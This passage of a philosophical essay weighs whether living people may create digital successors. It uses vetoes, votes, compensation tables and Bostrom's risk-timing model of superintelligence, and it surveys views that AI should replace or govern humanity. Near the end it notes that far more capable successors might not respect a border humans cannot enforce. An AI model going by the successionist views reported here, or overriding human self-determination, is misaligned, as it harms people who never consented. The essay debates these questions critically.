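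Almost everyone could accept this bargain beforehand. Afterwards, a strict utilitarian would want to take the last 0.01% too, because it could do far more good for the super-beneficiaries. The successors would never have agreed to the bargain, because they did not exist when the ten made it. They might say that deciding first gave the ten no right to keep anything back.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such arrangements by asking whether we would accept them among humans. If people could make babies every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many each person made, or require parents to set aside enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves, we might make them share one vote with their copies. Similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory. They would also answer part of the complaint against creators, since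 whoever wanted more successors would have to pay for them.

The ten might also design successors who wanted to leave humans their share. Many people would object to genetically engineering a child to be loyal to her parents, but Shulman and Bostrom point to two differences between that case and designing a digital mind. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. And an engineered child might suffer because her loyalty conflicts with her deeper wishes, while designers might be able to avoid such a conflict in a digital mind.

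Neither difference is enough by itself. Designers could also produce a contented slave with no inner conflict, and Kavka's case of the child conceived for sale suggests that this would be wrong even if the slave's life were happy. It matters what the successors would be designed to want. Leaving a ten-thousandth of the world's resources to the people who were there first would hardly restrict the successors' lives, and they might well think it fair. If the ten could rely on them to think so, they could meet Agar's worry by choosing which successors to create instead of refusing them all. But if the successors were free to change their minds about what was fair, the ten would have to trust them.

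## What if existing people disagree about creating successors?

The ten have to agree among themselves before they can set terms for the successors. Suppose six of them want COSTLY and four would rather have human descendants. If the loss of 20 points comes only from the work of raising successors, the four can avoid it by not helping. The six then fall to 60, and sixty successors live at 200. The four might dislike this result, but they keep their 80.

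The dispute is harder to settle if everyone bears the loss. The successors may need land and energy that all ten people now use, in which case creating a hundred of them would lower everyone's welfare to 60, including that of the four who object. People may give up their own welfare for a good cause, but that doesn't entitle them to give up someone else's. Even Shiller doesn't defend forcing replacement on people who oppose it, but letting the four stop the project would override the six who want it.

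### Vetoes, votes and compensation

The ten could let any one person stop the project, let the majority decide, or let the six go ahead if someone compensates the four for their losses. The first row of the table gives the easy case for comparison, assuming the four have no descendants.

| Arrangement | Each of the six | Each of the four | Who comes after them | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
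| The six bear all the costs | 60 | 80 | 60 successors at 200 | 12,680 |
| One veto stops the project | 80 | 80 | 10 human descendants at 80 | 1,600 |
| The majority decides | 60 | 60 | 100 successors at 200 | 20,600 |
| The six compensate the four | 47 | 80 | 100 successors at 200 | 20,600 |
| The successors compensate the four | 60 | 80 | 100 successors at 199.2 | 20,600 |

Parfit rejected a veto over every kind of treatment. A veto that covers only the loss of one's share of common resources is more plausible, and it would give the four the security that Scanlon thinks people have reason to want. But anyone who uses it is in the same position as the person with the casting vote, who needed Scheffler's multiple to be at least 950.

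Vetoes also become unworkable as the number of people grows. If each person is 99% likely to agree, independently of the others, ten people will all agree about 90% of the time, but a thousand people will all agree only about once in 23,000 times. A veto also favours whatever happens when nobody acts. Human descendants use land and energy too, so the six might ask why they can't veto ORDINARY. If everyone could veto every future, the ten could not choose any of them.

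A majority vote avoids deadlock, but it ignores how much each person loses. The six could put the whole loss of 200 points on the four, leaving them at 30 each, and win the vote by six to four. A fair vote would at least require people to share any loss they impose. And if only volunteers bore the loss, a majority opposed to the project would have little more right to forbid it than to forbid their neighbours to have children.

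With three futures to choose from, the result may depend on the order of the votes. Imagine that the ten rank them as follows:

- Four people prefer ORDINARY, then END, then COSTLY.
- Three prefer COSTLY, then ORDINARY, then END.
- Three would most like to be the last people, but want anyone who does follow them to live as well as possible, so they prefer END, then COSTLY, then ORDINARY.

COSTLY beats ORDINARY by six to four, ORDINARY beats END by seven to three, and END beats COSTLY by seven to three. If the ten vote between two of these futures and then between the winner and the third, the third will win. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide whether there will be successors.

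Compensating the four would protect them and still allow the successors to be created. The six could make up the 80 points the four lose in total by falling to about 47 each. The successors could do it much more easily, by giving up 0.8 points each. By giving up 2 points each, they could restore all ten people to 80, which would make COSTLY very similar to COSTLESS.

However, the successors can compensate the four only after coming into existence, and by then the four may have lost some of their best years. The six would therefore have to provide the compensation first and recover it from the successors later. The successors would start life with a debt they never agreed to, but they would have little reason to complain, since each would still have 198 points. The four would need to actually receive the compensation. Economists sometimes count a change as an improvement if the winners could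 compensate the losers, even if they don't, but without compensation the four would still be at 60.

Someone still has to decide how much compensation is enough. If each of the four decides for themselves, each still has a veto and can hold out for an enormous amount, because the successors have 20,000 points between them. If an outsider decides what would restore each person to 80 points, no one can hold out, but some may get things they don't want. Someone who wants to live in a human world might not think any amount of comfort made up for losing it. The outsider's estimate still seems fairer to everyone else, as long as compensation can repair the loss, which it can't when a person is killed.

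### When the living could gain

So far, creating successors has left the ten either worse off or equally well off. But very capable artificial minds might benefit living people, for example by curing their diseases, and self-interest could then favour creating them even at some risk of death. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, roughly artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, considering only what it would do for them. He leaves aside the moral status of digital minds and the value of future generations, so his argument gives no reason to think that successors' lives would be good to create.

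His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy young adult in a rich country. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

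(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The limit is so high because success would give people thirty-five times as many years as they risk losing. A 3% chance of 1,400 years comes to 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people would give up. If success added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Improving the quality of life affects the limit less when lives are very long. Doubling the quality of life after a successful launch raises the limit only from 97% to nearly 99%.

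The calculation treats every extra year as equally valuable. But as Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. So he also tries models in which each extra year matters less than the one before. If the value of a life rose only with the square root of its length, the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would be about 83%, probably still more than most people would knowingly take.

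In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the deaths from other causes in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the basic version is about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. The best delay is short if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. In more complex versions, he often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most from testing the finished system.

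### The old and the young

The best date differs from person to person. The table applies the two basic formulas to people with different prospects. The last column again assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Expected years left without the technology | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | none |
| 40 | 97.1% | about 9 years |
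| 60 | 95.7% | about 13 years |

If everyone waited the thirteen years that suit the last person, the first person would have about an 8% chance of living until the launch. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than the comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose or less time left to wait. Giving priority to the worse off would therefore favour an earlier date.

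Someone might object that people over seventy have already had a full life, so an early launch would mainly endanger the young for the sake of people with little left to gain. Bostrom thinks extra years seem unappealing in old age mostly because they bring illness and loneliness, which the technology is supposed to remove. Even now, old people often value their remaining time highly. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People also care about relatives of other ages, but he expects their concern for grandchildren and their concern for grandparents to roughly balance.

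These conflicts make a universal veto look even less workable. If each person could veto whatever worsened her prospects, the young would block early launches and the old would block late ones, so every date would be forbidden, and so would never launching. A majority vote would probably choose a date that suited people in the middle, and many of the oldest voters would die before then with no prospect of compensation.

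### Consent to a shared risk

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. But a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, even if the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including people who would rather go untreated.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Olle Häggström makes consent central. He grants that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, which even he thinks is perhaps too much, but he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This is a reasonable minimum, though it doesn't fully answer the minority's objection. If 60% of people accepted a 20% risk of killing everyone, the other 40% would face the same risk without agreeing to it. Under the model, they are compensated in advance,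 since even with a 20% risk they can expect 1,120 years of life instead of 40. But that relies on an outsider's estimate of what their lives are worth to them, and nobody could repair the loss afterwards.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and mostly only their well-being. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to a thousand. He considers it paternalistic to answer that they misunderstand their own preferences. Other readers who discussed the paper online similarly complained that totals of healthy years leave out ordinary wishes, such as that one's children have happy lives, that the world not end, or that it remain a world one can understand.

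Wanting the world not to end could change the result considerably. If someone values humanity's survival as much as another thousand years of her own life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody launches the technology, she has 1,040 years' worth of value to lose and 2,400 to gain. The highest risk she should accept then falls from 97% to 57%, and it falls further if she values humanity's survival more. Someone who cares only about the living should also approve of the choice in Parfit's story of the thousand-year lives.

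Bostrom replied to the online critics that he doesn't endorse the stance as a complete view. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where different theories are represented. In his view, philosophers can reasonably work out what each component implies. He also pointed out that he had earlier written papers from the impersonal standpoint. Häggström had expected this kind of defence, and thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones.

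The reply is a good defence of the method, but it also means that the 97% figure can't settle what anyone should do. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy without further argument. The model does establish that caring only about existing people doesn't automatically favour caution. The four who refuse COSTLY can appeal to their own interests only if successors would make them worse off. If successors provided medicine that gave them centuries of healthy life, the four might have a selfish reason to side with the six. But if a tool could provide that medicine just as well, none of the ten would have a selfish reason to prefer successors.

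### Who wants successors?

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium held in New York in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it around the "Worthy Successor", an artificial intelligence so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best one to carry it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella replied that most people in the room disagreed.

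The audience included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its members wanted different futures for humanity. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to do so. A researcher at a large AI company was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that AI systems learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. The reporter objects, much as Williams argued, that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us".

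*Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on *Overcoming Bias*, offers a different argument for accepting artificial successors. It claims that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, and that future AIs count as our descendants because they will inherit our culture. This might persuade someone who mainly wants to pass on her way of life. It gives less reason to accept them to someone who loves particular people, or who thinks our evolved indulgence is a poor guide to what we ought to do.

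Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the usual label for these views draws attention away from a larger group of people who reject purely artificial heirs but want to become posthuman themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. The ten would have to treat the two proposals differently, because a person who turns herself into a successor may be risking mainly her own life, while someone who plans for others to disappear is also deciding for them.

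It is unclear how many people hold such views. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks they are few but in very influential positions. Panickssery, who opposes artificial successors, believes a large fraction of people working on AI safety would choose them. If Lanier is right, a few people might make the choice before anyone holds a vote.

People also disagree about whether AI should govern. Teslo describes meeting people in San Francisco who think rule by a benevolent AI is one of the better outcomes available. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also opposes handing government to AI. In a statement that Zvi quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei compares it to autocracy and argues that people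 should not sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Zvi doubts that AI companies have a workable alternative and knows of no better plan than not building superintelligent systems. The ten could agree with Amodei and still create successors, as long as the successors didn't rule them.

### Dividing space

People who can't agree on one future might each have their own. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests such a bargain. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and run them by their present values. AIs that reason carefully about ethics would decide how to use the rest of the universe, aiming to create as much value as possible.

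Both sides might get most of what they want, because they care about different places. Most people care mainly about what happens on and around Earth, and they could hardly use distant regions, which would take so long to reach. People who want as many good lives as possible care most about those regions, because nearly all resources are there. For the ten, the bargain would resemble the first row of the table. The six could settle elsewhere and raise sixty successors at their own expense, while each of the four stayed at home with one human descendant. Total welfare would be 13,000, and the four would need neither a veto nor compensation.

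Bentham's Bulldog would accept a less equal bargain if necessary, because the good at stake is so large and democratic participation, including the four's votes, may be valuable only as a means to better decisions. But people often resent being excluded from a decision even when it turns out well, and the four could reasonably ask for more than a promise that wiser beings will choose correctly. Dividing space is attractive because the six don't have to win this argument first.

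They would still have to agree on what "maximal value" means. As Bentham's Bulldog notes, the best world on the total view might be bad on a critical-level view. If AIs found no objective answer, the AIs would follow a compromise among the theories that people would accept after careful reflection. In one illustration, people who accept the total view get half the votes in an imaginary parliament, those who accept a person-affecting view get 30%, and those who accept a critical level get 20%. Even so, many people on Earth might be horrified to learn that the result was a universe full of lives barely worth living.

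The bargain also depends on the successors respecting the border, and the four could not enforce it against beings much more capable than they are. And it offers nothing to a person who objects to successors existing anywhere, even if she will never meet them. She loses no welfare that anyone could compensate her for, and a veto over her share of common resources would not apply. To stop the six, she would have to claim a say over places she will never use, and the six could claim an equal say in whether those places stay empty.
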